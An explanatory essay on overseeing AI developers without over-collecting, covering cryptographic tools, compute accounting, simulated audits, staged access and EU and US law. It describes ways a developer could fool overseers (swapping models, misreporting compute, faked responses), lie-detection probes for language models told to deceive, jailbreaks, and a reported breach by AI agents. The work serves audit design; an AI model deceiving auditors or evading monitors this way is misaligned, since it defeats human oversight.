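# How to oversee AI developers without collecting more than the oversight needs

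## What each side needs from an inspection of an AI developer

In oversight of an AI developer, someone outside the company checks whether it follows a rule. The overseer may be a regulator, inspector, auditor or specialist evaluator, and the rule may come from a statute, a contract or the company's own published promises. For example, a rule might forbid releasing any model that gives real help to a person building a biological weapon. If the developer reports that its newest model passed a hazard test, the regulator wants to know whether this is true. The obvious way to find out is to take a copy of the model and run the test on the regulator's own machines.

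A copy of the model would answer the question, but it would also give the regulator the company's most valuable property. A model consists of its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and the code that runs them, and anyone who has both can use the model, modify it or pass it on. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators do obtain weights for certain high-stakes tests, but these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, and some are its own employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a leading model so that test questions could be kept secret.

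The regulator could instead send the questions to the model on the developer's servers, as any customer would. This protects the weights but makes the results less reliable. The developer can read every question and could train its next model on them. It could also answer with a safer model than the one it plans to release, and the regulator couldn't easily tell.

A workable inspection has to give the overseer an answer it can rely on, even if the developer would gain by cheating. It also has to give the developer a reliable limit on what the overseer learns, even if the overseer is curious or careless. The claim is the precise statement being checked, which in the hazard-test case is "this model scored below the danger threshold on this test". Leakage is anything the regulator learns beyond whether the claim is true. A regulator over-collects if it obtains, keeps or uses more than the check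 requires.

Overseers also benefit from assuring a developer that an inspection won't leak its secrets, because a party that fears leaks withholds evidence. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would learn how his security apparatus worked. To an outsider, such obstruction looks much like hiding weapons. Harack and colleagues also say that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification protocol partly because of worries that inspectors would learn the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. The severity of the conflict between verification and secrecy depends on the method, though. They argue that a check that demonstrated compliance and revealed nothing else might involve no trade-off.

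### What needs protection, and from whom

Developers most want to keep their weights and training methods from rivals. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters (2026) cited unnamed insiders who said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working inside the companies could take proprietary information to competitors, and that this fear also fed a dispute over what evaluators may publish. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. No inspection design can fully avoid this overlap. For example, if a model is safe because of an unusual training method, the developer cannot show why it is safe without revealing the method.

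Training data also need protection, because the selection is a trade secret and the data may include other people's copyrighted or personal material. Users' conversations need it as well, because people tell chat systems about their illnesses, legal troubles and unreleased products. The obvious way for an overseer to check whether a developer's filters catch dangerous requests is to read all of those conversations.

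An inspection that covers users' conversations needs the users' consent as well as the developer's, because the two want different things. A company under pressure might hand over conversations, which it loses little by sharing, to keep its weights in-house. It might also cite its users' privacy to block an inspection that would embarrass it, even if the users want somebody to inspect the developer. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) lists as one benefit of verification that customers could gain confidence that nobody is copying their data against their will.

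The overseer also has secrets, chiefly its test questions. Harack argues for protecting them because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and because a developer that has seen the questions can "teach to the test". Questions can also leak into training by accident. *Double Blind Evals* cites work by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training of roughly half of the 31 models they examined. A contract or a promise to keep no logs helps, but the evaluator still has to trust that no question ends up in a later training run.

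Anthropic describes developing a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to sort harmful nuclear questions from harmless ones. The agency had to keep some information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. To avoid sharing either, they tested the classifier on hundreds of synthetic prompts generated from examples the agency supplied. However, those prompts may not resemble what real users type.

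Besides rivals, an inspection has to guard against thieves, who can steal a developer's information from the overseer. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2025), a US bank regulator, told Congress that intruders had reached "highly sensitive information" about the financial condition of the institutions it supervises. According to a draft letter cited by Banking Dive, the intruders had access to more than 100 email accounts and roughly 150,000 emails, beginning in May 2023. *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then stopped sharing information with the regulator electronically, so the breach also reduced the evidence the overseer received.

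Other government agencies may also want the information an overseer holds. US law makes tax records confidential, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gave taxpayers' addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency. *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* (FedScoop, 2026) reports that ICE asked about nearly 1.3 million taxpayers and the IRS returned more than 47,000 matches. A federal judge found that the IRS had broken the law approximately 42,695 times (Fortune, 2026). The taxpayers had no say in the agreement between the two agencies, and users of an AI service could be in the same position.

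The last adversary is the overseer itself, which may use its access for purposes nobody agreed to, or may change after the developer has handed over its files. According to an Associated Press story, officials at the US government's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*). The story was about who directs the staff, not about company files, but a developer that trusts the current staff still has to consider who will direct them next year.

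### Three ways to limit an overseer

A designer can forbid the overseer from looking at information, forbid it from keeping or sharing what it has seen, or make it unable to see the information.

Forbidding an overseer to look is the easiest of these to put in place. A rule might confine inspectors to one building or to a named set of files. It works as long as they obey it or somebody catches them when they don't. Even obedient inspectors pose a problem. Harack and colleagues point out that human inspectors at a sensitive site can unintentionally detect more than their task requires, and that this was a key concern in Cold War arms-control talks.

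A ban on keeping information or passing it on lets the overseer see secrets but is meant to limit the consequences. In the tax case, officials faced civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosure, but the addresses still went out. The statute gave a taxpayers' group grounds to sue, and the courts blocked further transfers, but they could not erase what the recipient had already learned. The appeals judges noted that unlawful disclosures would "likely be difficult or impossible to remedy". The ban does not directly stop thieves, who have signed no agreement, but a duty to delete information leaves less for them to steal.

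The remaining option is to give the overseer the result of a check without showing it what was checked. The handler of a bomb-sniffing dog at an airport, for example, learns whether a bag is safe but not what the passenger has packed. A measuring instrument with a very simple display, a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's operator is not meant to read), or a mathematical proof might do the same for AI. Harack adds that people can examine a piece of code "down to the byte" and design it to store nothing beyond what its task requires, which nobody can do with a human inspector. An overseer that never held the weights also cannot lose them to a hacker or hand them over to another agency.

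This protection requires both sides to trust the equipment and whoever built it. It also keeps the overseer from noticing problems it had not thought to ask about. Human inspectors can notice such problems because they see more than they were sent to check, which is also why they might leak secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would have auditors see internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and decision logs, and it is hard to imagine a sealed device that could read meeting notes for signs of a careless culture. The paper proposes giving access to sensitive information through both secure channels and legal safeguards, which combines technical limits with prohibitions.

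### Structured transparency

Designing who learns what is called structured transparency, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives a standard account of it. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with the knowledge. In a secret ballot, for example, the public learns the totals but not how any individual voted.

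Their account also explains why even honest people easily collect too much. Information is hard to share in small pieces, which they call the bundling problem. A doorman who needs to know only that a guest is over eighteen also sees the name and address on the driving licence, because a birth date cut out of the card would convince nobody. Bundling would matter less if the doorman could not keep what he saw, but whoever receives information can usually copy it, and after that only legal or social sanctions restrain its use (the copy problem). A trusted third party who inspects on everyone's behalf ends up knowing more than anyone else did before, and then needs oversight too.

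Trask and Bluemke's framework divides the design task into five parts, which they illustrate using the example of a letter. The same parts apply to the hazard test.

| Part | In a letter | In the hazard test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The regulator never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves private matters out | Nobody can work back from the score to the weights or the questions |
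| Input verification | The signature | The regulator can confirm that the tested model is the one on release |
| Output verification | The wax seal | Both sides can confirm that the agreed test ran and gave this score |
| Flow governance | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows | Neither side alone can change the test or what comes out of it |

To protect output privacy, an inspection that releases only yes-or-no answers must also limit how often the overseer may ask. Suppose a developer agrees to reveal only whether a training run used more than a stated amount of computation. If the overseer can repeat the question with a different amount each time, it can halve the range of possible values with each answer. Twenty answers narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width.

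The framework explains how to control a flow of information but doesn't settle which flows are good. The paper that sets it out warns that people can use these tools to enforce a harmful flow just as precisely as a good one, and that one must always ask whom a flow is ideal for. If a developer and a regulator decide the design between them, they may leave out the users' interests, however good the engineering is.

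### Hashes, commitments, signatures and zero-knowledge proofs

Most of the technical designs rely on four cryptographic tools. The simplest is the hash, a string of fixed length, often 64 characters, that a public procedure computes from a file of any length. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different string, so two people who each hold a copy of a long contract can check that the copies match by reading out their strings over the telephone. Nobody can practically run the procedure backwards to recover the contract. But someone can still guess the contents of a very simple file. If it contains only the word "pass" or the word "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which string matches.

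A regulator that holds the hash of the tested model can later check whether the developer released the same file. A mismatch doesn't prove that the released model behaves differently, because changing one weight slightly produces a new hash for a model that behaves identically. Harack and colleagues treat the design of a fingerprint that would withstand such changes as a separate and very different problem.

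A commitment fixes a secret in advance without revealing it. Someone who claims to know Saturday's football result can write it down on Friday, seal it in an envelope and leave it with a friend. The friend cannot read the prediction, and the forecaster cannot change it after the game. A developer can do the same digitally by joining the secret to a long random number, hashing the two together and publishing the resulting string. The random number stops others from finding the secret by hashing guesses. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the secret and the number, and anyone can hash them again to check that the result matches the published string.

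Harack and colleagues describe a use of commitments that suits inspections well. The developer commits to a large set of records, and the overseer picks a small fraction for it to open. The developer cannot predict which records the overseer will pick, so it risks exposure if it falsifies any of them. Most of the records stay private. The commitment guarantees only that nobody has altered the records since the developer published it, not that they were accurate at the time.

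A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer makes it with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Unlike a signature on a cheque, it can't be transferred to another document, because it depends on the exact content of the file. Machines can sign files too, if each has its own private key. A valid signature on a test report shows that the report came from the holder of the key, but not that the report is true. Anyone who steals the key can also use it to make valid signatures.

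A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ana has a red ball and a green ball, identical apart from their colour. Ben, who is colour-blind, suspects they are the same colour. Ana wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben takes one ball in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, chooses at random whether to swap the balls, and holds them out again. Ana says whether he swapped them. They repeat this many times.

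If the colours differ, Ana gives the right answer in every round, so a true claim always passes. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or less than one in a million. A false claim therefore almost always fails, and Ben can make its chance of passing as small as he likes by asking for more rounds.

Ben ends up convinced that the colours differ, but he learns nothing else and still cannot say which ball is red. He knows each time whether he swapped the balls, so he could have written down every correct answer beforehand. In the hazard test, the developer would take Ana's part. It would publish a commitment to its weights and then prove that the committed model scored below the threshold, while the weights stayed on its own machines.

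## Deciding what to check and how much evidence it takes

Ana and Ben could settle their dispute because they agreed on the exact question. Most rules for AI developers are much less precise. An overseer can't test whether a developer has followed the rule "Do not release a dangerous model" until somebody decides which dangers count, which version of the model to test and what score is a failure.

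The overseer has to turn the rule it is checking into a claim that evidence could show to be false. It can then work out what evidence would look different if the claim were false, and start with whatever reveals least about the developer. Gathering evidence that would look the same either way is over-collecting, because that evidence can't help with the check.

A rule may no longer serve its purpose once it is turned into a claim that an overseer can check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that an overseer might establish beyond doubt that a model's training used fewer than a given number of operations, and still not know whether that limit addresses the danger that prompted it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) separate whether a company follows its safety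 policy from whether the policy is adequate. Since confirming a claim can leave the public no safer, its wording is worth debating before anyone collects evidence.

### Claims about a number, a behaviour and an organisation

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer takes on extra duties when training a general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these duties include assessing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents. Checking the claim "training this model took no more than 10²⁵ operations" requires a rule for what to count, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares at 10²⁵ operations although its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. That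 run exceeds the threshold only if the repeated calculations count.

The overseer doesn't need to see weights, code or data to check the number. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the developer accounts for all the work its chips did and shows that the total matches what they could have done. Suppose a data centre can perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months. The developer declares 3.3 × 10²⁵ for answering customers' queries and 5 × 10²⁴ for training one model, which leaves 2 × 10²⁴ unexplained. Even if the developer secretly used all of those to train the model, the training would total 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold.

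The sum is reliable only if the developer labels its computing honestly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a developer that says 80% of its computing serves customers and 20% goes to training, while the whole site is working on one large model. A developer could also present the pieces of one large run as several unrelated ones. Baker and colleagues therefore have the overseer confirm both that the declared uses are accurate and that the developer has left nothing out, such as a hidden data centre. This second problem is called coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no regime yet has an independent technical way to check the reported totals or the coverage, so for now a claim about training computation rests largely on the developer's word.

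A correct figure for training computation can also give a false picture of a model's capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to build a model with leading capabilities while staying under the training threshold. These include fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on selected examples) and using more computation each time the model answers.

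An overseer can check a claim about a model's behaviour by querying the model directly. To check that a model refuses requests for help with biological weapons, for example, the overseer has to specify the requests, the version of the model and its filters, and the failure rate it will tolerate. Ordinary queries may then be enough. If the model would comply with one request in a hundred, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of refusing 300 randomly chosen requests in a row. An overseer that sees 300 refusals can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1% for requests of that kind.

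People who want a weapon choose their requests deliberately. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and sees only the replies. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), this access cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs and has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). A refusal can also hide knowledge, so showing that a model refuses to explain something does not show that it cannot. To check whether the knowledge is missing, an evaluator may need a version without refusal training, or permission to fine-tune the model, which requires the developer to give more access than a test of refusals does.

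Developers can provide some kinds of evidence while disclosing very little. OpenAI told METR, an independent evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This statement disclosed almost nothing, but it was only as reliable as the company's word. Giving evaluators more time is also a fairly small concession, because it need not give them access to any new category of information. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with so little time can often find only obvious vulnerabilities.

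Whether a company follows its safety policy depends partly on what its staff do, which a reviewer can't learn by querying a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a reviewer could turn the policy into a list of controls and check each one. If the policy promises a hazard test before every release, a control might be that a named officer signed the test report before the release date. To check this, the reviewer would need only the signed page, with the results blacked out.

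They also grade evidence by how confidential it is. Organisation charts rank low, board minutes and staff interviews medium, and internal messages and system logs high. Charts and minutes mostly describe how a company means to work, so a reviewer who reads nothing else may not notice that practice has drifted from the policy. A reviewer could read those first, then check the logs for a few randomly chosen releases. Even this would not show whether staff take the policy seriously, because there is no formal record of that.

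### Three simulated audits

An overseer that cannot get inside access might ask for more queries instead, or for more computing power to analyse the answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured when these substitutes work. They simulated auditors by training probes, small neural networks that each carry out one audit using whatever information the researchers allow. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could score every combination of access, queries and probe size. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

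A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and the last one produces the answer. At the lowest level of access, a probe used only this answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.

| | Fairness | Manipulation | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the model's average decisions for two groups? | Did the developer report the model's response to this query or to a different one? | Is this reply a lie? |
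| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Amount of data | From 4 up to 100 queries for each estimate | Up to 1,400 queries for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Inside access cut the fairness audit's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap between the groups. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and larger sets of queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was big enough to use them. The gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an overseer that can see enough answers has little reason to demand access to the hidden layers.

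For the other two audits, the researchers used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A probe gives each response a number for how suspicious it looks, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher number than a randomly chosen honest reply. A score of 0.50 is no better than tossing a coin, and a score of 1.00 means every lie ranks above every honest reply.

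In the manipulation audit, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers chose a substitute that flipped the answer but left the model about equally confident. Probes given only the answers scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or parameters they had, because detecting a false answer would have required learning the model well enough to predict the true one. Averaged over all query and probe sizes, access to the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the first hidden layer 0.05 and the middle layer almost nothing, for a total of only about 0.69. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

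For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues used an existing dataset in which each model was instructed either to answer truthfully or to deceive. One model, asked whether Bishkek is a city, replied that it is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Probes with no hidden layers averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Those with one hidden layer averaged 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01.

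On average, access to one hidden layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. But with Mistral, the smallest of the four models, more transcripts could make up for missing layers. The probes that scored 0.90 also used information that a reader of the replies would not have, a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to its words. Probes that used only the text averaged 0.86.

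The probes scored much lower on unfamiliar kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tried the same probes on models that falsely told a user with harmful aims that they didn't know something, changed their usual answer, or misdescribed themselves. With full access and the most data, the average score dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. For the changed answers, two models' scores were close to 0.50. When the probes could see hidden layers, training on more transcripts made scores on the new lies slightly worse on average. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie.

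In a real audit, an overseer usually has one large model and few examples with known answers. The researchers had small classifiers that took only five inputs each, and they could train their probes on more than a thousand of them with the truth known for every one. Their dishonest developer may also have been easier to catch, because it passed on genuine hidden-layer readings from the wrong input. The experiment did not include a developer that forged readings to match the right one. Detection also depended on how the developer cheated. In a variant where the developer did not match the model's confidence, the numerical score alone was enough for nearly perfect detection.

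The probes were also simple. On the lie-detection task, logistic regression, which just adds up weighted inputs, did about as well as the best neural networks. The finding that computing power helped little therefore applies to the size of the detector, not to overseers that use computing power to search for jailbreaks or run long tests. The researchers treat their scores as minimums, since a better method might score higher with the same resources. But a real audit could also do worse, as the results on unfamiliar lies showed.

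A high AUROC can also be misleading when lies are rare. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is a lie, and a detector catches 90% of lies but wrongly flags 10% of honest replies. Out of 1,000 replies, it would flag about 100 honest ones and probably the single lie. Someone would then have to read all the flagged replies, so the oversight would again collect more than it needs.

The exact numbers are unlikely to carry over to other audits, but the comparison between tasks is useful. The fairness and manipulation audits used very similar classifiers, yet inside access barely mattered for one and was decisive for the other. A law that grants every auditor the same access will therefore give some too much and others too little.

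### Counting what the answers give away

An overseer can measure leakage in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. A yes/no answer reveals at most one bit on average, and less if the overseer could already guess it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies the same measure to whole models. If an auditor knows that a model is one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, and the answers to six well-chosen yes/no questions rule out all but 20, the audit has leaked log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.64 bits.

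Answers that each reveal little can together reveal a figure almost exactly if each one halves the range of possible values. Suppose an overseer knows only that a training run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁸ operations, and the developer agrees to answer questions of the form "was it more than this?" The overseer first asks about 10²⁶, the midpoint in powers of ten. If the answer is yes, it asks about 10²⁷, and if no, about 10²⁵. The exponents initially span a range of 4, so after ten halvings the range is 4/2¹⁰, or about 0.004. Since 10 to the power 0.004 is about 1.009, the overseer now knows the training computation to within about 1%, even though the developer never agreed to disclose it.

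This works because the overseer chooses each threshold after hearing the previous answer. If the two sides fix ten thresholds in advance, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the overseer learns only which of eleven intervals the run falls in, each spanning a factor of about 2.3. If they fix a single threshold that the law already uses, such as 10²⁵, the overseer learns at most one bit on average and needs no more. The agreement therefore has to set the thresholds and the number of questions before the developer answers any. It also has to cover later inspections and other overseers, who could otherwise pool their answers.

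Counting bits does not measure their value. Whether a developer uses a particular training method is a single bit, but it could be the company's most valuable secret.

Ordinary queries also leak information about a model, and their answers are usually much longer than a yes or no. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people with only query access worked out characteristics of a model, extracted its training data or trained imitations of it. Charnock and colleagues add that the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal its size and architecture. The lie detectors that scored 0.90 without hidden layers relied partly on such probabilities, so even that audit could have revealed something about the model's design.

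Ajarra and Basu try to reduce this leakage in fairness audits by asking narrower questions. In their example, the auditor picks two loan applicants, one from each group, and learns only the difference between the two decisions. If the difference is zero, the auditor knows the model treated the applicants alike, but not whether it approved both or refused both. The average difference over many pairs approximates the fairness gap. In their experiments, this method gave accurate estimates and leaked substantially less about the model than an audit that reconstructs the model first.

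The protection is only partial. If the difference is 1, the model must have approved the first applicant and refused the second, so the auditor learns both decisions. The developer also has to report most of the differences honestly. A more robust version by Ajarra and Basu repeats each question with similar pairs and takes the most common answer. It can tolerate some false answers, but not if the developer falsifies half or more.

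### Dangers nobody has foreseen

All of this assumes that the overseer knows what to look for. An overseer that may ask only agreed questions can miss a danger that nobody had thought of when the two sides chose them. The lie detectors that did well on one kind of lie and badly on others are a small example of this problem. A fixed scope can also constrain investigators after something has gone wrong. Goyal and colleagues report that the outside investigation of OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face's systems was limited to seven agreed questions.

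*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors be free to adjust an audit's scope as issues emerge, and to define their own measures instead of only validating the company's. This is a serious objection to collecting as little as possible. But an auditor with no limits on scope could end up seeing everything, leaving the developer with no assurance against leaks.

Staged access is a compromise in which the two sides agree in advance on several levels of access and on the events that allow inspectors to move up a level, such as an unexplained test result or a serious incident. Inspection starts at the lowest level, and the two sides don't have to predict the danger itself. The AI Act takes a similar approach to the source code of high-risk systems, which authorities may demand only after other checks have proved insufficient.

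Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access that could serve as stages. Black-box access with minimal information might suit a minor model update. Limited access to the model's internals, with more detail about the company's own tests, might suit a significant jump in capability. Full access to the internals might suit a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that major releases and serious incidents trigger new reviews, and that findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

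A trigger for deeper access works only if the overseer can detect it with the access it already has. Suppose the overseer gets hidden-layer access only when a model's answers look manipulated. In the simulated audit, probes that used only the answers did no better than chance, so a dishonest developer would set off this trigger no more often than an honest one. Some triggers should therefore not depend on the answers looking suspicious. The overseer could make deeper checks at random, on a fixed schedule, or after a report from an employee.

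The developer and the overseer also have to agree on who decides that a trigger has occurred. The developer can use that power to keep the next level closed, and the overseer can use it to open that level out of curiosity. A trigger such as "a significant jump in capability" is vague enough to allow either. A rise of ten points on a named test would be harder to dispute, but whoever picks the test is again predicting where the danger will appear.

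The overseer could also reserve a few questions whose number and answer format are fixed in advance but whose subject is left open. Ten yes/no answers on any subject reveal at most ten bits on average. But ten bits were enough to determine the training computation, so the agreement would have to limit how many questions the overseer may ask about one subject. The reserve and the stages let the overseer follow up a surprise without having access to everything from the start, though they can't guarantee that it finds a danger nobody has imagined.

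## Writing legal limits on what an overseer may demand, keep and share

Staged access limits an overseer only if the overseer cannot skip a stage. A statute usually prevents this for a public regulator, and a contract can do so for a private auditor. The legal limits cover six things: the overseer's power to demand information, the test of whether that information is necessary, what the overseer may use it for, how long the overseer may keep it, who else may receive it, and what the developer or its users can do if the overseer breaks the rules. A gap in one of these limits can undo the others. For example, a regulator that may demand only ten pages but may show them to anyone can still destroy a trade secret.

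### Data protection covers people, not companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and public bodies that handle personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Three of the principles in its Article 5 limit what an overseer can collect, use and keep. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation restricts the data to what is adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose. Storage limitation allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires.

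Suppose a regulator collects 500 conversations to check whether a chat service's safety filter works. The regulator should not receive the users' names, because it can judge the filter without them. It should not search the conversations for signs of tax evasion, and it should delete or anonymise them when the check is over.

The Court of Justice of the EU applied these principles to a public authority in 2022, in a case about a Latvian classified advertisements website. The tax authority had demanded details of every car advertised over about seven weeks, including the sellers' telephone numbers, and wanted a similar list every month afterwards. The court held that Article 5 bound the tax authority. It allowed bulk requests if the authority could show that it needed the data for a specific purpose and that the request covered no longer a period than strictly necessary. Under the GDPR's preamble,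 authorities should also make such requests only occasionally, in writing and with reasons, and should not ask for a whole filing system.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest AI models, follows a parallel data protection regulation with the same principles. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744) amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 but left both data protection laws in place.

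None of this protects a developer's own secrets. A company is not a person under the GDPR, so its training methods and source code are not personal data. Model weights are less clear-cut. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. Even when a model is not anonymous, the law protects the people in the training data, so a developer that wants to keep its methods secret has to rely on other rules.

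### The power to demand information

The AI Act makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for general-purpose models, such as those behind chat services. National regulators called market surveillance authorities supervise most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Office's main powers differ from the national regulators' in how much each can obtain and how soon.

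| Provision | What the overseer may obtain | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Documents and other information about a general-purpose model | Necessary for assessing the developer's compliance |
| Article 92 | Access to a general-purpose model, including source code | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Article 74(12) | Documents and training, validation and testing data for a high-risk system | Relevant, and limited to what the authority's tasks require |
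| Article 74(13) | Source code of a high-risk system | Necessary for checking conformity, and other checks are exhausted or insufficient |

Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A request for "everything relevant to safety" would be unlikely to meet that standard. Article 92 also lets the Commission or its appointed experts test the model itself through an application programming interface (a channel for sending queries by software) or "further appropriate technical means". It does not mention weights, so a developer and the Commission could disagree about whether that phrase covers access to them. The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

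The source code of a hiring tool has stronger protection than the source code of a leading general-purpose model. Under Article 74, a national authority must try testing and audits based on the developer's data and documents before it can demand source code. The Commission can skip this step if it is investigating a systemic risk, but must still give its reasons. This difference makes some sense, because a danger from a leading model could affect far more people and leave less time for a series of requests. The national power also has little use for now, because it serves to check the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus postponed until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

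Article 78 applies a more general test to all these powers. Authorities must request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) argues that this standard is too demanding for regulators, since the Act never defines "strictly necessary". But the missing definition could also help a regulator, because the regulator is the first to decide what the words mean. A strict test protects a developer only if someone independent can apply it before the developer hands over the information.

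That review can be limited, as it is under the Digital Omnibus, which gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can send a simple request, which the company may decline, or a formal decision, which it must obey. It can also enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the coercive measures are arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is necessary. Only the Court of Justice can rule on whether the AI Office's decision is legal.

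### Review before compliance

American constitutional law puts more weight on review before the company has to comply. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court considered a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could be jailed for six months and fined $1,000. The court struck the rule down by five votes to four because owners could not get a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced a penalty.

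The court did not require a warrant for every register. An officer could issue a simple written order, and a hearing would be needed only if the owner objected. If the officer feared that the owner would alter the register before the hearing, the police could guard it until then. A similar arrangement could suit an AI developer's logs. The developer would immediately hand over a hash of the log, which would reveal any later changes, and would hand over the log itself only if it lost the hearing.

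*Patel* has two limits that matter for AI. First, businesses in closely regulated industries get weaker protection. The court said it had recognised only four such industries, including mining and firearms sales, but a future court could add AI development. Second, the case concerned the hotels' rights, not their guests'. A developer may have a right to contest a demand for its users' conversations but choose not to use it.

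The main proposal for federal oversight in the United States, the FRONTIER Act (2026), would rely heavily on private auditors. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House of Representatives, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two committees on 23 July 2026. The bill would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The auditor would get all the information reasonably necessary for this check, but the developer could make the auditor read it on the company's premises and forbid notes and copies.

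The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would judge whether the safety measures were adequate. The developer could impose security rules on the verifier only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protecting the developer's secrets. The verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. This disclosure would not expose the developer's secrets, and it would let the government see when a favorable report rests on restricted evidence.

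The bill does not provide a hearing for a developer that thinks its verifier is asking for too much. The developer could refuse and wait for the Attorney General to sue, but the penalty can reach $1 million for each day of a violation. If *Patel* applies to demands from these private verifiers, a court might decide that a hearing held after the penalties have started comes too late.

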